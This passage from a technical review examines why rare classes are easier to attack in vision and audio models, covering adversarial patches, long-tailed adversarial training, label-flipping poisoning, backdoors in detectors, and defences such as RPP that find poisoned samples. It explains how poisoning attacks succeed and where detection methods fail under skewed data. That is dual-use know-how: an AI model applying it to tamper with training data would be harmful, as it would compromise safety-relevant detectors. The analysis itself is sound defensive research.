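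People kept a higher AP under the grey patch than any class except televisions, so their resilience may partly reflect detectors' ability to recognise a person from a head or legs alone. Many varied training examples could help a detector learn this, in which case class frequency would matter indirectly. But people also have several distinctive parts, and a detector might need few examples to learn those.

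### Context and the attacker's own data

Detectors use an object's surroundings as well as the object itself, so hiding a class may be easier if it usually appears in the same kind of scene. An attack on one class can also affect others. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the patch for people lowered AP more than the grey patch did in all 20 classes. They suggest this may be because people appear alongside most other objects.

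The patch for people hid buses better than the patch for buses did, and it hid horses much better than the patch for horses, which did not even hide them as well as plain grey. The shared surroundings of people and other objects might explain some of this, but the data used to make each patch could matter too. The researchers computed the patch for people from 10,000 images, whereas COCO has only 3,952 training images with a bus. If they computed the patch for buses from COCO as well, they had far fewer images for it.

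Uneven class frequencies can therefore hinder an attacker. An attacker who computes a universal patch from the same kind of data the detector was trained on will have few examples of a rare class, so the patch may be weak. Objects in rare classes would then seem harder to hide than they are. This matters less if the attacker can compute a separate change for each image or use a patch computed for a frequent class, which the results for buses and horses suggest is possible.

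### Resemblance to other classes

Trucks did worse than their frequency in the training data would predict, in both road and drone images. In Teli and Oh's ranking, trucks were always easier to hide than traffic lights, which appear in fewer training images. In Van Etten's clean images, trucks had a lower F1 than buses, which are probably rarer. Trucks have more lookalikes, such as vans and some cars, than traffic lights or buses do, and a detector that divides its confidence between similar classes may give the correct one a low score.

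Motorbikes kept only 24% of their AP under the "bike" patch from Liu and colleagues, compared with 44% for buses. The patch may have interfered most with classes that share features with bicycles, although motorbikes could have done badly for other reasons. The AP for bicycles fell to 0.03, probably because the patch caused false "bike" detections in many images. As in the example of cars mislabelled as buses, false alarms can ruin a class's AP even if the attack hides few of its objects.

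Resemblance and frequency may also act together, because frequent lookalikes push a rare class's scores down during training. Having few examples would then weaken detection of trucks more than of buses, since the training data contain many cars and vans that look like trucks. This would explain why not all rare classes are easy to hide, but the attacks described here did not vary frequency and resemblance separately. One could test this by removing the same share of truck and bus examples from the training data and comparing how much easier each class becomes to hide, then repeating the comparison with most of the vans removed as well.

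## Controlled experiments with image classifiers

An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture, which makes its training data much easier to control than a detector's. Researchers can discard a picture of a truck without also losing the cars and people that would often appear with it in a street scene. They start with a collection that has the same number of pictures in every class, discard pictures until the classes reach a chosen imbalance ratio, and train a classifier on the rest. They usually test it on equal numbers of pictures from each class.

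### Thinning out CIFAR-10

Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10-LT, a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10. The original collection has 5,000 training pictures and 1,000 test pictures for each of ten classes, all 32 pixels wide and high. Its classes have numbers from 0 to 9. For an imbalance ratio R, class i keeps this many training pictures:

n_i = 5,000 × R^(−i/9)

A ratio of 50 gives these class sizes:

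| Number | Class | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Aeroplane | 5,000 |
| 1 | Car | 3,237 |
| 2 | Bird | 2,096 |
| 3 | Cat | 1,357 |
| 4 | Deer | 878 |
| 5 | Dog | 568 |
| 6 | Frog | 368 |
| 7 | Horse | 238 |
| 8 | Ship | 154 |
| 9 | Truck | 100 |

Only 28% of the original pictures remain, so a classifier trained on this set has less data overall as well as more skew. The order of the classes is also fixed, so trucks are always the rarest class and aeroplanes the most frequent. The standard set-up therefore doesn't exchange the rare class for another, as the ideal experiment would. Comparisons with the balanced original partly make up for this.

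### The first systematic study

*Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) was apparently the first study of how skew affects resistance to attacks. Ordinary classifiers were of little use for this. At a ratio of 50, an ordinary network labelled 77.2% of clean pictures correctly but none under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the results under attack showed no differences between classes.

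They therefore used adversarial training. For each training picture, the procedure computes a small change that raises the network's error, then adjusts the network to label the changed picture correctly. This lowered clean accuracy to 62.3% but raised accuracy under PGD to 29.3%. They also ran AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that needs no tuning, and accuracy under it was 28.2%.

The difference between clean and robust accuracy is the boundary error:

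robust accuracy = clean accuracy − boundary error

It is the share of all test pictures that the network labels correctly until someone attacks them, much like the fall in recall for a detector. Dividing it by clean accuracy gives the equivalent of the attack success rate. These are the results for plain adversarial training under AutoAttack, with the last two columns calculated from the first two:

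| Imbalance ratio | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error | Share of correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.5% | 35.5% | 43.9 points | 55% |
| 20 | 74.1% | 32.0% | 42.1 points | 57% |
| 50 | 62.3% | 28.2% | 34.2 points | 55% |
| 100 | 56.7% | 26.0% | 30.8 points | 54% |

Robust accuracy fell by 9.5 points between the lowest and highest ratios, but the attack success rate hardly changed. On average, then, the more skewed networks did worse under attack because they made more mistakes on clean pictures. However, this average over all ten classes concealed opposite changes in the frequent and rare ones.

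Wu and colleagues found that both clean and robust accuracy fell from the frequent classes to the rare ones. Robust accuracy on the most frequent classes was higher than in a network trained on all of CIFAR-10, even though the skewed set has no more pictures of any class. A network trained on skewed data is biased towards frequent classes, which makes it harder for an attack to push a picture out of a frequent class and easier to push one out of a rare class.

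The researchers also trained a network on a balanced set as small as the skewed one, with about 1,400 pictures per class. It was less accurate than the full-data network in every class. This suggests that a shortage of data lowers accuracy on all classes, while skew lowers it on rare classes but not on frequent ones.

### Gains that vanish under a stronger attack

Wu and colleagues combined adversarial training with more than a dozen existing methods for long-tailed data. Several of them seemed to make the network much more robust until the researchers switched from PGD to AutoAttack:

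| Change to plain adversarial training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 29.3% | 28.2% |
| Rescale each class's weights by its number of examples | 73.8% | 39.1% | 28.2% |
| Make the weights of all classes similar in size | 72.7% | 36.6% | 29.8% |
| Subtract the logarithm of the class's count from its logit | 74.3% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

Rescaling the weights raised accuracy by almost 10 points under PGD, but by only 0.1 points under AutoAttack. The reason is the way PGD chooses its direction. For a picture of class y, it moves the features along

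Σ p_i (w_i − w_y), summed over the other classes i

where p_i is the probability of class i and w_i its weights. If the logits are very large, the network gives the correct class a probability near 1 and all others a probability near 0, so the sum almost vanishes and PGD gets no direction. If the logits are very small, all the probabilities are about equal. PGD then moves every picture of a class in the same direction, towards the average of the other classes, and ignores which class would be easiest to reach.

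To confirm this, the researchers multiplied all the weights by the same factor, which doesn't change any predicted label. Accuracy under AutoAttack stayed the same, but accuracy under PGD rose whether they made the weights larger or smaller. Methods for rare classes often change the size of the logits, so if PGD is the only test, a network can seem more robust when the attack has just become weaker. Many published results for individual classes have this limitation. An exception is *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026), which measures rare classes separately under AutoAttack.

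### How much worse rare classes do

Later papers give figures that show how large the differences between classes can be. Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, report averages for all ten classes of CIFAR-10-LT and for the rarest eight. From these, one can work out the average for the other two, aeroplanes and cars. With plain adversarial training, the results were:

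| Classes | Clean | PGD | Share of correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes and cars | 97% | 79% | 19% |
| The other eight | 46% | 13% | 71% |

Results were even worse for trucks, the rarest class. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) found in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* that a network with plain adversarial training at a ratio of 50 recognised 12.7% of trucks in clean pictures and 1.0% under PGD. The attack succeeded on 92% of the trucks that the network had labelled correctly, compared with 44% of correctly labelled pictures across all classes. The recognised trucks were probably the clearest ones, which makes the attack's success rate more striking.

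When Wu and colleagues trained a network on the balanced CIFAR-10, birds, cats and deer had markedly low robust accuracy, but trucks did not. The shortage of training examples is therefore the most likely reason that trucks did so badly in the skewed set.

The differences are smaller at a lower ratio. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, report results for the five rarest classes at a ratio of 10. For plain adversarial training, they were:

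| Class | Training pictures | Clean | PGD | Share of correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1,391 | 51% | 15% | 71% |
| Frog | 1,077 | 62% | 18% | 72% |
| Horse | 834 | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Ship | 645 | 64% | 17% | 73% |
| Truck | 500 | 54% | 10% | 81% |

Trucks were again the easiest to attack, but the other four classes were almost equally easy, even though there were more than twice as many dogs as ships. The percentages suggest that the researchers thinned the test set the same way as the training set, leaving only 100 test trucks. With 10 of 100 trucks labelled correctly under attack, the 95% interval is 6% to 17%, so the figure for trucks is not very precise.

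### Cats are weak without being rare

Frequency doesn't explain every weak class. Cats are the fourth most frequent class in CIFAR-10-LT, but Wang and colleagues found that a network trained with a correction for class counts did badly on them, as well as on horses, ships and trucks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) reports that cats were the least robust class under AutoAttack at an imbalance ratio of 50, even though they had more than 13 times as many training pictures as trucks.

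The cause is probably that cats look like other animals. In the network that Wu and colleagues trained on balanced data, the features of cat pictures were scattered and partly overlapped with those of other classes, so a small change to a cat picture could make the network assign it to another class.

On the skewed set, plain adversarial training gave higher accuracy on cats than balanced training did, because cats outnumber the six classes after them, including dogs. Correcting for the class counts removes this advantage. A class can therefore be weak because it is rare or because it resembles others, and a method based only on class counts won't correct the second problem.

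Zhao and colleagues similarly call class frequency only a proxy for how hard a class is to defend, because some rare classes are easy to tell apart from the rest and some medium-sized ones are not. They also found that attacks often make classifiers mistake rare classes for frequent ones, especially when the two have similar features.

### How adversarial training can harm rare classes

Adversarial training can even make a rare class easier to attack than ordinary training does. Cho and colleagues prove this in a model with two classes. Each picture is a list of n random numbers with standard deviation 1, and their mean is η in the frequent class and −η in the rare one. The frequent class has r times as many examples. An attacker can shift every number by up to ε, which is smaller than η.

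The best ordinary classifier adds up the numbers and also takes into account that the frequent class is r times as likely. Adversarial training prepares for the worst shift, after which the numbers vary around only η − ε or −(η − ε). Each number then gives weaker evidence about the class, so the classifier relies more on the class frequencies and moves its boundary further into the rare class. The error rates for the rare class under attack are:

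- ordinary training: Φ(−√n(η − ε) + log r / (2√n η))
- adversarial training: Φ(−√n(η − ε) + log r / (2√n(η − ε)))

Φ(x) is the probability that a value from a standard normal distribution is below x. The second error is larger whenever r is above 1, because η − ε is smaller than η. With n = 4, η = 1 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Training | Ratio r | Rare-class error under attack | Frequent-class error under attack |
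|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Ordinary | 50 | 49% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial | 50 | 83% | 0.2% |

Adversarial training still achieves its aim here, lowering the error over the whole skewed mix from 3.3% to 1.8%, but it does so by sacrificing accuracy on most of the rare class.

However, the model leaves out the main benefit of adversarial training, which is that it teaches a network to depend on features that are harder for an attacker to change. Real pictures contain both these features and others that are easily disturbed. In the model, all n numbers are equally reliable, so both kinds of training produce the same classifier when the classes are balanced.

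Cho and colleagues also tested the prediction on CIFAR-10-LT with a pixel budget of 2 out of 255, a quarter of the usual one. Adversarial training improved robust accuracy over all classes, as expected, but the ordinary network had higher robust accuracy on the rarest classes. An ordinary network can't have much of a lead at the usual budget, where the one tested by Wu and colleagues had no robust accuracy left. The comparison relied on PGD, which may have been too weak against the ordinary network if that network's probabilities were close to 0 and 1. A test with AutoAttack would show whether the ordinary network really resisted attacks on rare classes better.

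### Correcting for class counts

RoBal, the method Wu and colleagues developed, has four parts. First, it rescales the features and the class weights to a standard length, so that only the angle between them affects the logit and small weights don't put a class at a disadvantage. Second, it adds the logarithm of each class's count to that class's logit during training. This raises the logits of frequent classes more, so the network has to learn stronger evidence for the rare ones. Third, it requires extra margins between classes. Fourth, it penalises the network for giving different outputs for the clean and attacked versions of a picture. If training doesn't include the count-based terms, a multiple of the logarithm of each class's share can be subtracted when the network is used. At a ratio of 50, RoBal raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 74.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.2% to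 32.0%.

Most of this came from adding the logarithms of the counts, a method called balanced softmax. For a picture of class y, its loss is

−log(n_y e^(z_y) / Σ n_i e^(z_i))

Yue and colleagues added the parts of RoBal to adversarial training one at a time. On a small network, balanced softmax alone reached 29.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, the same as the complete method, and used about half the training time and memory.

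They then added data augmentation, which randomly changes the training pictures, for example by rotating them or altering their colours. On a larger network, RoBal reached 30.5% under AutoAttack, balanced softmax 32.8%, and balanced softmax with augmentation 37.2%. Augmentation accounted for 4.35 points of the 6.66-point gain over RoBal.

Augmentation also reduced robust overfitting, in which a network gets worse at resisting attacks on new pictures as training continues. This problem is severe for rare classes. In the tests by Cho and colleagues, a network with balanced softmax recognised 22.0% of trucks under PGD at its best point in training and 8.7% at the end. Across all classes, the share fell from 35.9% to 29.4%.

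The variety of augmentations seems to matter most. When Yue and colleagues tested 14 kinds one at a time, 13 failed to improve robustness, but robustness rose steadily as they allowed more kinds. Earlier studies on balanced data had found that augmentation alone did not help in this way. A hundred pictures of trucks may contain too little variety, even with the right weight in the loss, but results averaged over all classes can't confirm this explanation for trucks in particular.

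### Responding to the weakest classes

TAET, the method of Wang and colleagues, looks for weak classes by their errors instead of their counts. It trains on clean pictures for the first 40 of 100 rounds and on attacked pictures after that. The loss in the second stage has three terms:

- the average of the class losses, so that every class counts equally;
- the squared distance of each class's loss from that average;
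- the sum of the squares of each class's share of the total loss.

The second and third terms grow when a few classes have much higher losses than the rest. Cats can therefore get extra weight even though they are not rare, if the network classifies them poorly.

Wang and colleagues measured balanced robustness, the mean of each class's robust accuracy. This equals ordinary robust accuracy on a test set with the same number of pictures per class, but on a skewed test set it prevents the frequent classes from dominating the average. At a ratio of 10, balanced robustness under AutoAttack was 30.6% for TAET and 25.3% for balanced softmax, a difference of 5.31 points. The difference was only 0.7 points on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images whose classes are naturally skewed by a ratio of 59.

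Cho and colleagues instead train a second network as a teacher. They build a balanced set by repeating pictures of rare classes and leaving out pictures of frequent ones. At a ratio of 50, this gives 2,500 pictures per class, so each truck picture appears 25 times. The teacher undergoes adversarial training on this set. The main network then trains on all the original data with balanced softmax, and an extra term in the loss pulls its output for each attacked picture towards the teacher's output for the clean version.

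This raised the share of trucks recognised under PGD to 36.9%, from 1.0% with plain adversarial training. The attack succeeded on half of the correctly labelled trucks, down from 92% and close to the 45% for all classes. Since the original training pictures were the same, much of the weakness of trucks must have come from how the network learned from the skewed data, not only from the small number of examples. The paper's headline gain for trucks, 20.3 points over RoBal, compares the networks at the end of training. When each network is taken at its best during training, the gain is 3.8 points.

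A 2026 method changes the attacks used during training. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, give rarer classes a larger perturbation budget, which pushes the boundary away from them. For class y, the budget is

ε_y = (1 − α)ε + αε × √(log K_y) / m

where K_y is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class y, and m is the average of √(log K) over all training pictures. With α = 0.5 and ε = 8, the budget at a ratio of 50 is 4 for aeroplanes and about 16 for trucks, while the average over the training pictures remains 8. The budgets start at zero and grow during the early part of training, to keep the attacked pictures from changing too abruptly. In tests with the same budget for every class, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.6% to 37.5% when combined with balanced softmax and augmentation. Setting α too high made the network less robust.

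Zhao and colleagues adopt these budgets and also measure which pairs of classes the network confuses under attack. They add margins only between those pairs, with more emphasis on errors that mistake a class for a frequent one. Accuracy under PGD for the rarest eight classes rose from 13.2% with plain adversarial training to 27.9%. RoBal, the oldest of these methods, reached 26.7% in the same comparison, so the advantage over it was small.

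The methods are hard to rank across papers. Wang and colleagues found TAET better than balanced softmax, but Zhang and colleagues measured 27.9% accuracy under AutoAttack for TAET and 34.6% for balanced softmax with augmentation. Yue and colleagues had measured 37.2% for balanced softmax with augmentation on a somewhat different network. The 2.6-point difference between the two results for that combination is nearly as large as the gain Zhang and colleagues report for their own method.

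### The cost to frequent classes

Giving rare classes more weight moves the decision boundaries towards the frequent classes. This does little harm if pictures of frequent classes are far from a boundary, but with an adversarially trained network, many correctly labelled pictures are close enough for an attacker to push them across. Even a small shift can therefore expose many pictures of frequent classes to attack.

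The crudest method is to show the network each class equally often. At a ratio of 50, it sees each truck picture 50 times as often as each aeroplane picture, so it may memorise the few trucks while learning less from the thousands of aeroplanes. When Wu and colleagues tried this, average clean accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.6%, and average accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 28.2% to 24.3%. Weighting the loss by class instead raised average accuracy under AutoAttack slightly, to 29.0%.

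Balanced softmax has a subtler problem. The margin it requires between an aeroplane and a truck is log(100/5,000), or −3.9, so training treats the two labels as equally likely when the truck's logit is 3.9 higher than the aeroplane's. In use, the network would label such a picture a truck. These negative margins give the network less reason to learn features that distinguish aeroplanes from trucks. RoBal compensates by adding a margin that grows with the number of training images in the class, although Cao and colleagues recommend on theoretical grounds that rare classes get the larger margins.

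Even the better methods lower accuracy on frequent classes. The averages reported by Zhao and colleagues imply that their method lowered accuracy under PGD for aeroplanes and cars from 79% to 65%. Accuracy on the other eight classes rose by about as much, and there are four times as many of them, so the overall average rose. This trade-off might not be worthwhile for a detector in a car if pedestrians were the frequent class.

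### What applies to detectors

The classifier experiments are the strongest evidence so far that rarity itself can make a class easier to attack. The bias behind this result also exists in detectors, because their classifiers learn from class counts in much the same way, but the effect there may be much larger or smaller.

One reason is that these tests count any wrong label as a success, whereas a detector that labels a truck as a car still reports a vehicle. The 92% success rate for trucks could therefore greatly overstate how often a similar attack would hide a truck from a detector. In a detector with softmax, however, background is the most common class, so attacks that push rare classes towards common ones could hide many trucks by getting them classified as background. CIFAR-10 has no background class, so these experiments can't show how often that would happen.

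The classifier experiments also leave out localisation. In a two-stage detector, the network that proposes regions can find even very rare objects, as it did on LVIS, so an attack on that network might hide rare and frequent objects about equally well.

Each CIFAR-10 picture shows one main object, and the attacker can change every pixel in the picture. In a street scene, a patch on a truck changes only part of the truck, and the detector can still use the road and the other vehicles as evidence.

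The training also differs. These classifiers usually start from random weights, so the hundred trucks in CIFAR-10-LT are the only trucks they see. Most detectors start from a backbone trained on a much larger collection, which probably reduces the gap between rare and frequent classes. The figures for individual classes also come mainly from adversarially trained networks, whereas most detectors have had only ordinary training. The test with a budget of 2 out of 255 is closer to their situation, and in that test the ordinary network did better on rare classes than the adversarially trained one. Estimates of how easily rare objects can be hidden from ordinary detectors should therefore not rely on the 92% figure.

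## Poisoned training data and rare classes

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can train the detector to give an object a low score, so they don't have to lower the score at test time. Annotators, companies that supply labels and people who contribute images to public collections may all have this access.

If someone deletes the box around a tram, the tram becomes part of the background, and training lowers the "tram" score there. If someone relabels the box "car", training also raises the "car" score. With enough altered labels, the detector misses or mislabels trams in every image. In a backdoor attack, the altered labels appear only in images that contain a trigger, such as a small pattern. Trams in other images keep their labels, so the detector learns to find trams in general but ignore them when the trigger is present.

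### A hundred altered labels

Suppose a training set contains 100,000 labelled objects in 80 classes, and someone alters 100 labels in one class. The effect depends on the size of the class:

| | Class of 200 | Class of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class's labels altered | 50% | 0.2% |
| Largest fall in overall accuracy if the class is lost | 0.2 points | 50 points |
| Largest fall in mAP if the class is lost | 1.25 points | 1.25 points |

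Overall accuracy here is the share of objects labeled correctly in a test set with the same class proportions as the training set. mAP weights all 80 classes equally, so it shows the loss of a rare class better than accuracy does. But losing a class entirely lowers mAP by 1.25 points only if the class had a perfect AP. If its AP was 40, mAP falls by 0.5 points, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation between training runs.

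An ideal classifier's score for "tram" is the share of similar-looking boxes with that label. If someone deletes labels at random and a share q remains, every tram's score is multiplied by q, and its hiding margin falls by −log q. This drop is 0.69 for the class of 200 and 0.002 for the class of 50,000. At a detection threshold of 0.3, a tram in the smaller class whose score falls from 0.45 to 0.225 is no longer detected, while one whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.45 still is. Hiding the second tram would take 134 altered labels in the smaller class, but more than 33,000 in the larger one. Real networks can be affected less than this, since a few wrong labels may not change their scores, or more, since they may fail to learn a class with few correct labels.

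### Trucks labelled as cars

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested label changes on a rare class of vehicle, using sound instead of images. The data were about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at intersections in Melbourne. Cars made up 84% of them and trucks 2.7%, with about 182 trucks in the training set. A small network classified each recording from its spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time. Dahme relabelled some of the training trucks as cars and repeated the training three times for each number of altered labels:

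| Labels altered | Overall accuracy | Test trucks classified as cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 86.4% | 95.7% |

The 48 labels are 0.5% of the whole collection but 26% of the training trucks. The last row can't be quite right, because it lists more altered trucks than the training set contained.

Dahme also gives a limit on how much of this damage overall accuracy can reveal. If a class makes up a share β of the data and the attack affects only that class, then

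fall in accuracy ≤ β

The limit holds for any network or attack, provided the test set has the same proportions. It applies only to overall accuracy, and the average of the six class accuracies could fall by up to 16.7 points if the network misclassified every truck.

The results are less clear about how easily the attack succeeded. About three quarters of the training trucks kept their labels, so a network that recognised trucks well should still have classified most of them correctly. Misclassifying 96% of the trucks should also have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy didn't fall at all when 48 labels were altered. The clean network may already have misclassified many trucks, for example as buses, which could explain these results. It was only 3 points more accurate than a network that labels everything "car", and Dahme doesn't report how many trucks it recognised. The test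 set was also small. The success rates are consistent with a test set containing 39 trucks, and 37 successes out of 39 have a 95% interval of 83% to 99%.

Dahme argues that the same weakness exists in thermal cameras, radar and lidar, where pedestrians and cyclists are often rare in the training data. The limit on accuracy applies to any classifier, but the 95.7% success rate doesn't carry over, because the experiments included no pedestrians and no detector.

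### Small groups are not always easy targets

Poisoning can also target a group within a class, such as one kind of aeroplane. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, added mislabelled examples of a group to the training data without changing the existing data. After they added 126 pictures, a CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 74% of the pictures in one group, while its accuracy on other pictures stayed about the same.

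That group was one of the more vulnerable ones, and the damage varied widely across groups. In a test on face photographs grouped by annotations such as age and race, the worst-affected group lost 40 points of accuracy. The ten worst-affected groups lost 14 points on average, even with twice as many poisoned examples as clean ones.

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, counted how many poisoned examples it took to make a linear classifier get half of a group wrong. The best predictor was how much worse the classifier would do on the clean data if it were changed to misclassify the group. Groups were easy to poison when this drop in performance was small. According to Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, group size made no difference in these experiments. But a linear classifier has only one straight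 boundary, so it often can't misclassify a small group without also misclassifying its neighbours.

Gupta and colleagues then tested neural networks and found that the smallest groups were the hardest to poison. They flipped the same share of labels in every group, up to two thirds in a set of internet comments and four fifths in a set of celebrity photographs. On average, the smallest groups lost only 4 points of accuracy in the comments and 9 in the photographs. With two thirds of the labels flipped, a group of 314 comments lost 48 points and a group of 5,541 lost 79. The group of 314 lost 2 points with the smallest language model and 82 with a larger one, probably because larger networks can memorise exceptions for small groups.

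The small group in the last example, harmless comments that mention Buddhists, belonged to a large class. Even if someone flips most of the group's labels, the network can still learn the right answer from the many other harmless comments. With a rare class such as trams, the detector can learn the label only from the trams themselves. These results therefore suggest that an unusual type of car may be hard to poison, but they provide little evidence about trams. They also hold the share of altered labels fixed, whereas the main advantage of attacking a rare class is that an attacker can alter a large share of it by changing only a few labels.

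### Backdoors and class frequency

Dahme also tried a backdoor on the rare trucks by adding a bright square to the spectrograms of the 48 relabelled recordings. The network then classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars, with or without the square. Dahme concludes that backdoors on very rare classes work like plain label flipping, because too few correct examples remain for the network to learn the class.

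The experiment covers only one rare class and one number of altered labels, and the square would also have been unnecessary if the clean network already recognised trucks poorly. A study of image classifiers suggests that backdoors on rare classes can still depend on their trigger. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced nine of the ten digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to about 30 pictures each, for an imbalance ratio of 200. They added a trigger to 18 of these rare pictures and relabelled them as the frequent digit. The classifier then gave the frequent label to more than 95% of test pictures with the trigger. With a much fainter trigger and the same share of altered labels, the attack succeeded only 22% of the time, so the relabelling alone can't explain the result. The attack altered about 7% of the rare pictures, compared with 26% of Dahme's trucks. Whether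 a backdoor turns into label flipping may therefore depend on the share of the class that the attacker alters.

Lin and colleagues also found that backdoors succeed more often as the data become more skewed. They tested nine kinds of attack with faint triggers, always poisoning 0.3% of the training set. All nine succeeded more often at an imbalance ratio of 200 than on balanced data, by 6 to 23 points. Part of this increase may come from ordinary mistakes, since a network biased towards the frequent class will sometimes predict it without a trigger.

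*AnywhereDoor* gives more direct evidence about detectors. In it, Lu, Shan and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who controls the whole training process and then distributes the finished detector. A single detector learns many triggers, including one for each class that makes objects of that class disappear. The average success rates for these class-specific triggers were:

| Detector | Pascal VOC, 20 classes | COCO, 80 classes |
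|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 86.2% | 54.1% |
| DETR | 91.1% | 55.5% |
| YOLOv3 | 97.5% | 54.7% |

The backdoors lowered mAP on clean images by only 1.2 to 3.2 points.

Lu and colleagues found that frequent classes were the hardest to hide with a backdoor. VOC contains 21 times as many people as buses, so a random selection of poisoned images may include too few examples that train the detector to ignore people, compared with the many that train it to find them. Frequent objects also appear in images meant to teach other triggers. An image poisoned to hide chairs, for example, keeps the correct label for any person in it, so it trains the detector to find people while a trigger is present. This can undo what the detector learned from images poisoned to hide people.

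When the researchers returned to random selection, attacks on specific classes failed, but attacks on all objects at once still worked. The researchers report these results, like those in the table, only as averages over classes, so it is unclear how much harder people were to hide than buses. The experiments also use each dataset's existing class sizes, so they don't isolate the effect of class frequency.

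An attacker who controls training can compensate by choosing more images of frequent classes, as Lu and colleagues did. An attacker who can only contribute data can't control which images are drawn during training, so would probably find rare classes easier to target.

### Why skew weakens the search for poisoned samples

One defence is to find the poisoned samples and remove them before the final training. Many methods look for samples that stand out from the rest of their class. Activation clustering, for example, groups samples by the network's internal features and treats an unusual group as suspect. In skewed data, the few clean samples of a rare class can look unusual too, and the poisoned ones may be too few to form a separate group.

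Lin and colleagues compared twelve such defences with their own method, RPP (randomized probability perturbation), on versions of CIFAR-10 with one frequent class and nine rare ones. The table shows the share of poisoned pictures that RPP and four of the others found when the trigger was a simple pattern:

| Method | Balanced | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 97.8% | 39.2% | 0.0% |
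| Spectral signatures, which looks for outlying features | 93.1% | 29.7% | 0.1% |
| TED, which follows features from layer to layer | 100.0% | 76.9% | 46.7% |
| IBD-PSC, which rescales the network's parameters | 99.4% | 85.4% | 51.7% |
| RPP | 98.5% | 100.0% | 83.3% |

Skew can also cause false alarms. SCALE-UP, another defence, treats a picture as poisoned if the network's prediction is unusually consistent when the picture changes. A network biased towards a frequent class makes consistent predictions for clean pictures too. On MNIST, SCALE-UP wrongly flagged 17.5% of clean pictures at a ratio of 2 and 84.3% at a ratio of 100.

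RPP also relies on consistency, but it adjusts for this bias. It first trains a network on the suspect data, so that the network learns any backdoor. For each picture x, it adds random noise three times and averages the largest change in any class's probability:

score(x) = average over the noisy copies of max_k |p_k(x) − p_k(x + noise)|

A strong trigger keeps the prediction steady, so poisoned pictures tend to have low scores. RPP sets its cut-off for suspicious scores by computing the same scores for pictures known to be clean. With 100 clean pictures and an allowed error rate α of 5%, it flags any picture that scores no higher than the sixth-lowest clean score. If skew makes the network's predictions steadier in general, the clean scores also fall, which lowers the cut-off.

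One of the method's two guarantees limits the expected share of clean pictures wrongly flagged to α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of known clean pictures, or about 6% with the settings above. This limit assumes that the known clean pictures are representative of the clean training pictures, which may not be true if the known clean pictures are balanced across classes and the training set is skewed. False alarms reached 29.6% in some tests on CIFAR-10. When the known clean pictures had the same skew as the training set, false alarms for the simple trigger were between 3.0% and 12.4%.

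The other guarantee is about finding poisoned pictures. Lin and colleagues state that RPP is certain to detect one if the size of its trigger is at least

σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the probability of the attacker's label when the trigger is present, ζ is the cut-off and q is an upper limit on how often noisy pictures without the trigger get that label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The published proof, however, seems to establish only the converse. It gives a minimum for a poisoned picture's score and shows that this minimum falls as the trigger gets larger. A low minimum doesn't ensure a low score, so a picture with a large trigger could still escape detection. The measured detection rates are safer to rely on.

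Those rates also fall as skew increases. At a ratio of 200, RPP found 41.5% of the poisoned pictures for one of the ten triggers. When an attacker used fainter triggers and poisoned 10% of the data to make up for it, RPP found 99.7% of the poisoned pictures in balanced data and 46.5% at a ratio of 200. Its false alarms may be especially harmful for rare classes. At that ratio, each rare CIFAR-10 class has 25 training pictures, so a false alarm rate of 14%, if it were the same for every class, would remove three or four of them. All these tests used image classifiers. Applying RPP to a detector would require some way to score an object that produces no box.

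### Checks that would reveal a lost class

If poisoning makes a detector miss a class in every image, measuring recall separately for each class reveals it. The test labels have to come from a source the attacker couldn't reach, because a tram with no label in the test set doesn't count as missed. The number of test objects needed depends on how much recall has fallen. If recall used to be 40%, a healthy detector would miss six independent objects in a row less than 5% of the time, so six are enough to raise a strong suspicion that the class is gone. Smaller changes take more objects:

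| Fall in recall | Labelled test objects of the class |
|---|---|
| 40% to 0% | 6 |
| 80% to 60% | about 36 |
| 40% to 30% | about 180 |

The last two figures are for a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the fall in recall, when normal recall is already known. If normal recall is only 10%, it takes 29 objects to notice even a fall to zero.

Checking many classes at once requires a stricter standard, or some will raise false alarms by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% over 80 classes, each with a normal recall of 40%, a check for complete loss needs 15 objects per class, or 1,200 in total. For the 1,203 classes of LVIS, it needs 20 per class, or about 24,000. Finding the objects may take more work than labelling them. If a class makes up 0.2% of all objects, randomly chosen images would have to contain about 7,500 objects to include 15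 of that class. Searching for the class specifically takes less work, but the search shouldn't rely on the suspect detector, because any objects it misses would be left out of the check.

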